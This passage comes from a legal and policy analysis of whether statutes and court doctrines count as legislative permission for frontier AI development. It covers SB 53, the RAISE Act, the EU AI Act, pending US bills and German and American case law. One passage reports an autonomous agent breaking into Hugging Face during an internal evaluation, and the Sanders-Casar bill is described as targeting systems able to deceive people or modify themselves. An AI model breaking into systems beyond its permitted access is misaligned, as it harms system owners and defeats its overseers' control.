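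The analysis also lists what legislators changed in 2025 to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the clause that displaces local rules on catastrophic risk, so the one protected permission in SB 53 was a late concession. The bill was last amended on 5 September and the committee met on 11 September, so some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. None of the listed changes concerned whether companies may train frontier models.

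Outside groups also argued over the bill's terms. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill exempted smaller developers, endangered trade secrets and punished paperwork errors too heavily. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation. Anthropic supported the bill because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and because it would hold competitors to practices that Anthropic and others already followed. In their letters, neither the business groups nor Anthropic treated a halt to development as an option for the Legislature.

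Supporting SB 53 did not necessarily mean supporting AI development. The more than fifty organizations that supported the bill included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 organized an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. A group can want training to stop and still back a reporting law as the best available measure. Some legislators may have reasoned the same way, though none had a chance to vote for anything stronger.

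The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's record lists two unanimous votes, 37 to 0 in the Senate and 10 to 0 in the committee itself, but both came before the bill was final. When the Senate voted, the bill dealt with whistleblowers and the public computing cluster, and Wiener had not yet added the duties on safety frameworks and incident reports. The committee voted before the September amendments. When Newsom signed the finished bill, he presented it as proof that California could protect its communities while its AI industry kept growing. He clearly approved of the industry, but this approval came from the governor rather than the legislature, and it did not distinguish frontier development from the rest of AI.

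### The prohibition New York passed and then removed

New York's legislators passed a prohibition similar to the one in SB 1047. The version of the RAISE Act they approved in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a chemical or biological weapon.

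Under this clause, a company whose tests revealed such a risk would have had to fix the model or withhold it. The amended act lets the company make that decision under its own safety framework.

The prohibition disappeared during negotiations between Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the result as closely aligned with California's law, SB 53, with lower fines than the original bill. Hochul similarly said publicly that the act built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for leading technology states. Matching California's law is a reason for rewriting the whole bill, but it explains the loss of the prohibition only because SB 53 had none, and it does not address whether the prohibition was a good idea.

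The removal is more significant than a change in an early draft because legislators had already enacted the ban on certain releases. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed amendments in its next session. Hochul signed the original text in December 2025, and legislators knew what the ban said when they later voted for the amendment that replaced that text and removed the ban.

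Someone could reasonably call this a choice to permit those releases. At least for releases, it meets the question test better than anything in California's 2025 record, because the legislature already had a written refusal before it. It also meets the power test, since the legislature could have kept the clause and let the governor decide whether to break the agreement.

Yet removing a prohibition only restores the law as it stood before. If a town repeals a bylaw against selling spoiled milk because state food law already covers the subject, the town has not endorsed selling it. A New York legislator could have thought that ordinary negligence law would deal with a reckless release, especially since the amended act leaves that law intact. Another may have disliked losing the clause but preferred the amended act to a fight with the governor. Legislators voted on the whole package, which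 also contained the new rule against developing a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement.

The deletion is still the closest example in the American state record of a legislature deciding that companies may do something dangerous with a frontier model. But the clause concerned deployment. Even if it had survived, a company could have trained the model that failed the test, so neither enacting nor deleting it settled whether training should go ahead.

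### Binding rules or voluntary ones in the EU

The European dispute was about whether rules for the most capable models should be binding on companies. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, which included duties for developers of foundation models, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to publish standard descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

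The three governments argued that the danger lies in how people use AI systems, not in the technology itself. They also wanted European companies to compete with American ones, and France and Germany each had a prominent developer (Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany). The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the matter to self-regulation. On 8 December 2023, after three days of talks, the two sides agreed on the binding duties that became Chapter V.

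The options under consideration ranged from voluntary codes to enforceable duties and did not include a ban. Members had tabled more than 3,000 amendments in the Parliament's committees, so someone may have proposed forbidding a class of models, but neither the Parliament nor the Council included such a prohibition in its negotiating position. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. Defeating the bill would have left general-purpose models with no AI Act duties and, as with Marlow's first statute, would have left development lawful.

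The negotiators knew that some people wanted development to stop. The Future of Life Institute's letter appeared while the Parliament was drafting its position, and in April 2023 a dozen members of the Parliament, including the two leading the work on the act, replied publicly. They thought parts of the letter were too alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules to steer its development and called for an international summit.

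This reply is some of the best evidence that European legislators considered a pause and preferred rules. But it records the view of twelve of the Parliament's 705 members, and the Parliament never voted on a pause. The same legislators did vote on outright bans elsewhere in the act. They prohibited practices such as social scoring and argued for months over police use of live facial recognition, which they prohibited with exceptions. That contested prohibition is evidence that the EU chose to allow the police uses it exempted, but legislators held no comparable debate over training.

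### Congress, the states and the June 2026 order

The congressional vote people cite most often is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to delete a restriction on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed the bill by a single vote earlier that year, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version had instead made the restriction a condition of receiving federal money.

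The clause would have given developers something close to a permission that states could not override, and the Senate refused to grant it. But senators were not voting on frontier development itself. A senator could vote to preserve state powers over children's safety or the imitation of musicians' voices without objecting to larger models. Ted Cruz, the restriction's main supporter in the Senate, voted to delete it after a compromise collapsed, so the roll call is weak evidence of what senators believed. The House vote is even weaker evidence. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the budget bill but said afterwards that she had not known the clause was in it and would have opposed the bill if she had.

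President Donald Trump made a clearer statement about permission in an executive order he signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, not a law passed by Congress. According to MeriTalk, this one directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for developing or distributing AI models.

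Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, hours before it was due to start. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the abandoned draft also described government screening as voluntary, but the signed version added language to prevent it from being read as a clearance requirement. The White House therefore considered government clearance and deliberately ruled it out.

Even so, the disclaimer only limits what agencies may claim to do under this order and does not permit anything. Congress could still enact a licensing system without contradicting it, although Trump might veto the bill. A president also probably could not forbid private companies to train models without a statute, so Trump was turning down less power than the wording suggests. The order is good evidence that an elected official rejected an approval requirement, which is different from deciding that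 training should go ahead.

### Bills for review and shutdown

On the day Trump signed the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 10 November he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require government review before a developer first releases a covered model or releases a substantially modified one. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

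The NSA would have 30 days to review a model after receiving it, and could extend the review by another 30. If it recommends changes in time, the developer would generally have to make them before release. If it misses the deadline, the bill allows the developer to deploy the model anyway, according to MeriTalk.

That last rule would turn an agency's silence into permission. Hart doubted that silence shows assent, but here Congress would have defined in advance what silence means. A clause banning the release of all covered models would contradict the rule, so the bill passes the act test for release. It would expressly permit the release even of a model that the NSA had been too busy to examine. The bill does not require approval for training or purely internal use, and a company could do both for as long as it liked before the 30 days began.

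Earlier bills also proposed public review. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy and fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. S. 5616, which lapsed when the previous U.S. Congress ended in January 2025, proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and cloud services behind them. Congress has had formal proposals for federal oversight before it for two years, but neither chamber has voted on any of these bills.

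The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene after something has gone wrong. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would have to be able to stop their systems and would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

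The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The systems must also be offered to third parties, and an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside an internal evaluation with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill can be used to stop a model, but mostly after it has been developed.

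Some supporters of the Kill Switch Act would go further. Rep. Ted Lieu's office published an endorsement from Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Leahy called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. Votes for the bill would therefore come from both people who accept frontier development under emergency controls and people who want to prevent much of it. As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January 2027.

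### The bill to pause development and ban superintelligence

One pending bill would have Congress refuse. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

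The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and an approval requirement. According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), the ban covers developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as a ban on release, which is narrower than the sponsors' wording. The bill would also forbid systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

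The pause is the part of the House bill that would affect current frontier development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the bill's general threshold as 10^25 operations, the figure the EU uses for systemic risk. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above that threshold, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. No state frontier AI law contains a comparable pause. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the House bill could face up to 20 years in prison.

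After the pause, developers would submit plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public release. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that companies building advanced AI would also need a federal charter. Like the revised statute in Marlow, these approvals would give some developers a far better claim to democratic authorization than the laws they now comply with do.

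Casar seems comfortable with that consequence. He told reporters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and he hopes the technology will produce medical breakthroughs. In a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI "is less regulated than the average food truck". Food trucks need permits in most American cities, so the comparison implies that he wants AI companies to need them too. Sanders was more concerned with who decides, and said that the American people and people throughout the world must determine humanity's future instead of a handful of technology companies.

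### Whether leaving a bill without a vote is consent

Neither chamber had voted on the Sanders-Casar bill by early December 2026. The Senate version was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reports that Sanders again demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech on 2 December. Supporters of the view that the laws authorize development could argue that Congress now has the text of a ban before it and has let training continue.

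Congress's silence is weak evidence of consent, because Congress leaves nearly all bills without a vote. Judging by the numbers on the two versions, members had introduced about 16,000 bills since January 2025. Only a few hundred become law in a typical two-year Congress, and most of the others die in committee. If inaction on a bill counted as consent, Congress would have consented to thousands of things that most members never discussed, often including both sides of the same dispute. The argument is still stronger than it would have been in 2023, because ignorance no longer explains the silence, at least among the members who handle technology policy.

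Committee chairs decide which bills their committees take up, and the majority party's leaders decide which bills the chamber debates. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but only after the committee has had it for 30 legislative days. With an election in November, the sponsors had little time to try. The lack of a vote therefore mostly reflects the leaders' priorities. They may have expected the bill to fail or wanted to spare their members a difficult vote.

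Opposing the bill would not mean approving of development either. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said he preferred a more measured approach. He has also called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China to end the AI race. A legislator with his views might vote against the bill and still want much more control than current law provides.

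Congress's silence may become more informative. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers, has asked her party to make a pause and a ban its first priority. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. If Democratic leaders decline for two years to schedule such bills from their own members, it will be fair to infer that the leaders do not want a pause, but whether most members agree will still be a guess.

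A recorded vote against a ban would be different. Suppose that in 2027 the House fully debated an amendment to stop all training above 10^25 operations and rejected it by 300 votes to 135. Members would have faced the question and had the power to refuse, and some of the 300 would presumably have explained why they wanted training to continue. But a rejected amendment does not become law, so developers would still train under a bare permission, with no enacted words to rely on if a later Congress changed its mind. The vote would therefore not be an authorization under the five tests, although many people would reasonably say that the House had decided to let training go ahead.

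## Court decisions on when a statute counts as a choice to permit a technology

Legislators rarely record what they have decided about a technology as a whole, so judges sometimes have to infer it from the statutes. No court has ruled on whether a frontier AI statute permits frontier development, but German and American courts have considered what legislatures decided about nuclear power, gene technology and tobacco. In the tobacco case, the US Supreme Court concluded that Congress meant cigarettes to stay on sale, largely because it had passed laws that required warnings and restricted advertising. A developer could use the same kind of argument to claim that SB 53 permits frontier development.

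### Kalkar and the decisions reserved to parliament

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder makes plutonium as it runs and can produce more fuel than it consumes. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. A local court rejected his claim, but the higher administrative court in Münster doubted that the permit had a valid legal basis. Its ruling, summarized in English as OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1977), held that the act's licensing section was unconstitutional insofar as it covered fast breeders. The judges thought parliament had to write more concrete rules for a technology with such consequences for public safety and citizens' rights.

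The case went to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which agreed in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) that only parliament could decide whether to permit the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The Court considered this a fundamental question because the answer would affect citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions and would require intensive regulation. Under what German lawyers call the doctrine of essential matters, the legislature must settle such questions by statute, and licensing officials may not use a permit to settle one that parliament hasn't. The doctrine doesn't give parliament a monopoly of power, since the Court insisted that the government and the courts also have democratic legitimacy.

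The Court then held that parliament had settled this matter in the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Section 7 required a licence to build or operate a reactor, and officials could grant one only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. In the Court's view, these provisions covered all the essential questions.

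Section 7 allowed officials to license a reactor even if they could not completely rule out an accident, provided that the probability of one was as low as possible. The worse the potential harm, the lower that probability had to be. The Court did not require parliament to declare openly that it accepted the remaining risk, because parliament bore political responsibility for the consequences either way. Parliament also did not have to set numerical limits, which the Court thought would soon fall behind the science.

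The Court said the 1959 decision also covered fast breeders, although parliament had not yet examined that technology or the disposal of its waste. The Court excused this partly because Kalkar was only a prototype. Building it would help parliament decide about industrial use, which would not happen before the 1990s. This reasoning is more permissive than the scope test, under which a decision about ordinary reactors would not necessarily cover a new type with different dangers.

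The Court also held that the constitution may oblige parliament to re-examine such a decision if unforeseen developments call its basis into question. All public bodies must try to recognize possible dangers in time, a duty that the German environment ministry (BMUV) cites in *Constitution and Laws*. But the Court left it to the political bodies to judge whether a danger had become probable. A citizen who believes that parliament has waited too long would therefore struggle to prove it in court.

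The reactor at Kalkar never operated. Protests, financial problems and changes in party politics ended the project, and in 2002 parliament turned the Atomic Energy Act into a law for phasing out nuclear power. Parliament could therefore revise its 1959 choice in practice as well as in law.

Kalkar supports the idea that a legislature can authorize a dangerous technology by regulating it, but the act in that case required official approval and listed promoting the technology among its purposes. Like Marlow's revised statute, it let officials grant or refuse approval. The farmer was also challenging a permit that officials had issued. A company needs no licence to train a model in Germany, so a court has no official decision whose legal basis it can examine.

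### A plant without a law behind it

Eleven years after Kalkar, another German court applied similar reasoning to a technology on which parliament had not legislated. Hoechst, a chemical and pharmaceutical company, planned to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages. State officials approved the second stage, which would extract proinsulin, from which insulin is made, and then reversed their decision.

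A group of citizens challenged Hoechst's permits in court. On 6 November 1989 the highest administrative court of the state of Hesse, in Kassel, ordered the company to stop building. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* quotes the court, in translation, as reasoning that nobody could build or operate a plant that used gene technology "as long as the Parliament does not specifically allow" its use.

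In Kalkar, the need for a statute limited what officials could license. The Kassel court treated the absence of a statute as a prohibition on the company. If its rule applied generally, nobody could start using a technology with effects as serious as those of nuclear power or gene technology without express permission, even if no law prohibited it.

A Bundestag paper identifies one substantive provision then in force in Germany, an ordinance amended in September 1988 that required officials to involve the public when licensing gene technology production plants. Federal safety guidelines were binding only on federally funded research. The Kassel court did not treat any of these rules as a decision to allow the technology. Its ruling is therefore evidence against inferring permission from procedural rules, but only moderate evidence, because the government issued the ordinance without a vote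 in parliament.

Critics objected that the Kassel court had reversed the presumption of liberty. The German constitution protects property, the freedom to pursue an occupation and a general freedom to act. A private company can exercise these rights without a statute, but the state needs one to restrict them. On this view, the court used a rule meant to limit the state against a private company. It also imposed a ban that parliament had never enacted, which is hard to justify by appealing to parliament's right to decide.

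The best answer to the critics is that the neighbours also have rights. The constitution protects life and health, and the Federal Constitutional Court has long held that the state must both refrain from violating these rights and protect them against other private parties. When the state permits a dangerous plant, it approves a risk to the neighbours. This argument justifies strict conditions on a permit, and perhaps refusing one where officials cannot assess the risk, but it does not show why a plant that makes insulin safely should wait for parliament to debate the whole of gene technology.

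The choice of presumption also affects who gains from delay. Under the Kassel rule, opponents of a technology can stop it by blocking a bill, whereas under the ordinary presumption of liberty, its supporters can block a bill to protect it.

In this case the delay was short because a bill was already under way when the Kassel court ruled. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had adopted its opinion on the draft on 22 September (Bioethik-Kommission Rheinland-Pfalz, 1990). The Gene Technology Act took effect on 1 July 1990, less than eight months after the ruling. Its purposes included protecting people and the environment and providing a legal framework for developing and using gene technology. Companies had to register their plants or obtain permits, and an applicant that met the conditions was entitled to a permit. The act therefore gave the kind of express permission the Kassel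 court had demanded.

The German example does less well on the power test, which asks whether the legislature could have refused the technology. A European directive of 23 April 1990 already governed work with genetically modified microorganisms in closed facilities, and Hasskarl (1994) points out that the directive limited the German legislature's discretion. The Bundestag could decide much about how to regulate the insulin plant, but it probably had less freedom to refuse the technology altogether.

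### What Congress settled about reactors

American judges described a similar choice about nuclear power in the same year as Kalkar. The Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corporation wanted a licence to operate a reactor it had built. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the licensing hearing had excluded the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and disposing of the waste. The federal regulator then held a separate hearing on those effects and made a general rule about them. An appeals court overturned the rule because it considered that hearing's procedures inadequate.

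The Supreme Court reversed this decision because judges may not normally make an agency follow more elaborate procedures than Congress requires. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Rehnquist (1978) wrote that nuclear energy might or might not turn out to be cheap and safe, but that Congress had made "a choice to at least try nuclear energy". Congress or the states would have to decide whether that choice had proved wrong, and judges could not reopen it while reviewing a licence.

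The case turned on hearing procedures, so the Court did not need to decide what Congress had chosen. Still, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is good evidence for Rehnquist's description. It requires a utility to obtain one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to operate it, each after a safety review. Congress had made its decision through an approval requirement, and Rehnquist still described that decision as an experiment that could end.

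In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a 1976 California law that barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, had argued that federal law left no room for such a ban. The Court held that Congress had reserved decisions about radiation safety for the federal government, but that states kept their traditional power over whether they needed a power plant and what it would cost. The Court accepted that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not regardless of other considerations.

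California's stated reason was economic. A reactor that ran out of room for its spent fuel might have to close, and customers would pay for the loss. The Court accepted this and declined to look for a hidden safety motive, partly because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. It said that a ban based on safety would have been invalid, although two justices disagreed with that part. Tarlock (1983), an environmental lawyer, thought the Court was right to define the conflict between federal and state regulation narrowly.

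*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) arose after plutonium from a Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, in November 1974. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued the company over the contamination. The jury awarded compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Kerr-McGee, which held a federal licence, argued that punishing it for unsafe practices amounted to regulating nuclear safety, which only federal officials could do. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It found that Congress had assumed injured people could still sue under state law and was willing to tolerate any tension with federal regulation.

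After these three decisions, a federal licence allowed a utility to run its reactor under federal safety law. California could still decide that it did not need the electricity, and the utility could still have to pay for injuries despite the licence. Even a statute that clearly permits a technology may therefore leave others free to refuse it for their own reasons and leave its owners liable for the harm it does. Someone can think the frontier AI statutes authorize development without thinking that they protect developers from local zoning rules or lawsuits.

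### How the Supreme Court reasoned from warning labels

Tobacco law resembles the frontier AI statutes more closely, because Congress had never required a licence to sell cigarettes. Between 1965 and 1992 it passed six statutes on smoking and health. They required warnings on packages and advertisements, banned broadcast advertising, ordered regular reports to Congress on addiction, and made some federal grants to states conditional on their prohibiting sales to minors.

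In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to restrict how companies sold and promoted tobacco to young people. The act lets the agency regulate drugs and devices, and the FDA reasoned that nicotine is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000).

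Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who wrote for the majority, did not doubt that smoking was dangerous. According to *Supreme Court rules that FDA cannot regulate tobacco industry*, she called it perhaps the most significant single threat to public health in the country. Her argument, which FindLaw reproduces, can be set out in five steps:

1. The 1938 act does not let the FDA leave a drug or device on the market if nobody can use it safely for any therapeutic purpose.
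2. The FDA had found that tobacco was unsafe and caused more than 400,000 deaths a year.
3. If the act covered tobacco, the FDA would therefore have to ban it.
4. Congress had ruled out a ban, because it knew about the dangers when it passed the six statutes and chose to regulate labels and advertising instead.
5. An act that would require a ban could not apply to a product that Congress meant to leave on sale, so the FDA had no power over ordinary tobacco products.

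The fourth step is where permission is inferred from regulation. O'Connor wrote that the "collective premise" of the six statutes was that companies would continue to sell tobacco. But the warning requirement alone fails the act test, as Marlow's original statute did, because a duty to print warnings is compatible with a ban on cigarettes.

O'Connor had evidence besides the warnings. The 1965 act stated a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing consumers about health. Another federal law called tobacco marketing one of the country's greatest basic industries and declared that stable conditions in it were necessary to the general welfare. A policy of protecting an industry's trade does conflict with abolishing the industry, at least until Congress changes the policy.

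The legislative record also supported her conclusion. In 1963 members of both chambers introduced bills to put smoking products under the FDA's control. The secretary of health, education and welfare, Anthony Celebrezze, urged Congress against this because it "might well completely outlaw at least cigarettes", which he thought the public would not accept after its experience with Prohibition. Congress did not enact the bills, and it went on legislating about tobacco for decades while the FDA repeatedly told it that the agency had no power over ordinary tobacco products. Members therefore knew that a ban was possible, had the power to bring one about and chose a milder law. This is much stronger evidence on the question and power tests than anything in the record of SB 53.

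The Court added that Congress was unlikely to have let an agency decide the future of such a large industry under a general law. Later cases developed this point into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Like the German doctrine of essential matters, it reserves large decisions for the legislature. But in Kalkar officials needed a statute to license a technology, whereas in the tobacco case they needed one to restrict it. If the legislature has said nothing, the German doctrine may therefore disadvantage a company that depends on a permit, while the American doctrine disadvantages the agency.

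The permission O'Connor found was also narrow, because it only stopped the FDA from acting under the 1938 act. Congress could still have banned cigarettes. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site notes that state tobacco rules and the powers of other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, remained intact.

### The tobacco dissent and the 2009 act

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the statutes Congress passed from 1965 onwards had not removed the FDA's authority over tobacco, according to Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown and Williamson Tobacco Corporation*. Individual members may have assumed that the agency lacked this authority, but they had not written that assumption into the laws. Breyer thought one could just as easily infer that Congress had left the matter open.

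Breyer also attacked the third step of O'Connor's argument. He argued that the FDA would not have to ban cigarettes, because it could weigh the effects of a sudden ban on millions of addicted people, including the growth of a black market. The majority replied that the 1938 act requires the FDA to judge whether the product itself is safe to use, which is separate from the harm a ban might cause. If Breyer was right, the FDA could have regulated tobacco without conflicting with Congress.

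He also argued, in a passage that CancerNetwork quotes, that even if he was wrong, any limit on the FDA's power to ban cigarettes would restrict only its "choice of remedies, not its jurisdiction". If Congress wanted cigarettes to stay on sale, the FDA could not remove them, but it might still be able to stop companies from advertising them to teenagers. This seems the stronger argument, because one can accept O'Connor's inference that Congress permitted cigarette sales and still reject her conclusion that this leaves no room for other regulation.

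Congress largely adopted this arrangement in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that the act expressly gave the FDA power over tobacco products. The act also barred the agency from banning all cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. One of its stated purposes was to continue to permit the sale of tobacco to adults, so judges no longer had to infer permission from warning labels. However, states kept the power to prohibit sales.

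The 2009 act also made it illegal for companies to suggest to consumers that a tobacco product was safe, or less harmful, because the FDA regulated it. Congress evidently thought people might mistake regulation for approval, even though it had chosen to keep tobacco on sale.

Courts have not extended the tobacco inference to every industry with its own statutes. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act. The agency had cited the tobacco case and later climate legislation to argue that it lacked this power. The majority found no conflict, because regulating emissions would not lead to a ban on cars and the later statutes mostly promoted research and cooperation. *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks* (2013) says the two decisions are difficult to reconcile. The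 2007 decision shows at least that a later, milder statute does not always displace an older, stronger one on the same subject.

### Applying the tobacco argument to SB 53 and the AI Act

No court has tested this reasoning on a frontier AI law, so applying it to SB 53 or the AI Act is only an analogy. Suppose that in 2029 California's Attorney General asks a state court to halt a training run as a public nuisance, an old and general ground for stopping conduct that endangers a community. The developer answers with O'Connor's argument. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they knew that frontier models might cause a catastrophe, but they praised the state's AI industry and required only plans and reports. The developer concludes that the legislators assumed training would continue and that a court cannot use an older law to stop it.

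The developer is right about the assumption but has less support than the tobacco companies had. SB 53 contains no policy of protecting AI commerce to the maximum extent, and its savings clause leaves other legal duties in place, which makes it hard to argue that the Legislature implicitly displaced nuisance law. The developer could cite the failure of SB 1047 as evidence that California had rejected stronger rules, but the governor vetoed that bill after the Legislature passed it, whereas Congress itself had declined to put tobacco under the FDA.

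Nuisance law also allows a court to order something narrower than a ban on every frontier model, such as requiring the company to secure its data centre or pause one run. O'Connor's argument depended on an older law that would have required a complete ban, and without such a law there may be no conflict to resolve. A California court interpreting California statutes does not have to follow a decision about federal ones. The Attorney General might still lose, perhaps because nobody can prove the danger, but probably not because SB 53 had permitted the training.

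The analogy would be closer if Congress passed a disclosure law for frontier developers and a federal agency then used an older statute to stop them from training. The developers could cite a federal precedent about federal law and also invoke the major questions doctrine. Those who want the agency to keep its powers would be wise to have the disclosure law expressly preserve them.

A developer in the EU might use a version of the argument to challenge a national ban. The AI Act's aims of promoting trustworthy AI and supporting innovation resemble the tobacco policy clause more than anything in SB 53 does. However, those aims cover AI in general, while Congress had expressed support for the tobacco trade in particular. The AI Act also lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, so EU legislators cannot have assumed that every model would stay on the market. The Court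 of Justice would in any case look first at how far the act harmonizes national law, and would have no reason to start from American cases about labels.

### Applying the German decisions to AI

The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning in Kalkar applies fairly well to frontier AI development. If AI systems could displace much human work or contribute to mass casualties, the decision to build them would affect citizens' freedom and living conditions at least as much as nuclear power did. A German court that took this view could hold that the decision is fundamental and belongs to a legislature.

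The AI Act less clearly contains such a decision. A developer would argue that the EU's legislators chose to promote AI and regulate its most powerful models, and that a general choice can cover technologies they have not examined, just as the 1959 Atomic Energy Act covered fast breeders. An opponent would reply that the 1959 act set the essential conditions for building a reactor, while the AI Act sets none for training a model and does not apply to most development before release. The opponent has the better argument about training, though the developer's argument about release is reasonable.

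Even if the opponent is right, training is not necessarily unlawful. Kalkar required a statute before officials could license reactors, and nobody licenses training. To stop a developer, a court would have to go further, as the Kassel court did, and treat the lack of a decision as a ban. A resident of Frankfurt might ask a court to do so by challenging the building permit for a new data centre, but he would probably lose. The Kassel ruling came from one state's court in interim proceedings, and parliament made it obsolete within months. The resident would also have to show that the data centre endangered him in particular. A farmer next to a reactor can do this, but a model that escaped human control might threaten people in Tokyo as much as people living nearby.

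The duty to re-examine may be the part of Kalkar most useful to critics of frontier AI. EU legislators settled the rules for general-purpose models in 2024, and models have changed greatly since then. Under the reasoning in Kalkar, a permission may need to be reconsidered when the facts behind it change. But this duty comes from German constitutional law, so it binds German public bodies and not the EU's legislators, and even German courts leave the assessment largely to politicians. It is therefore more useful to critics as an argument in parliamentary debate than as a legal claim.

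### Whether a later ban would owe developers anything

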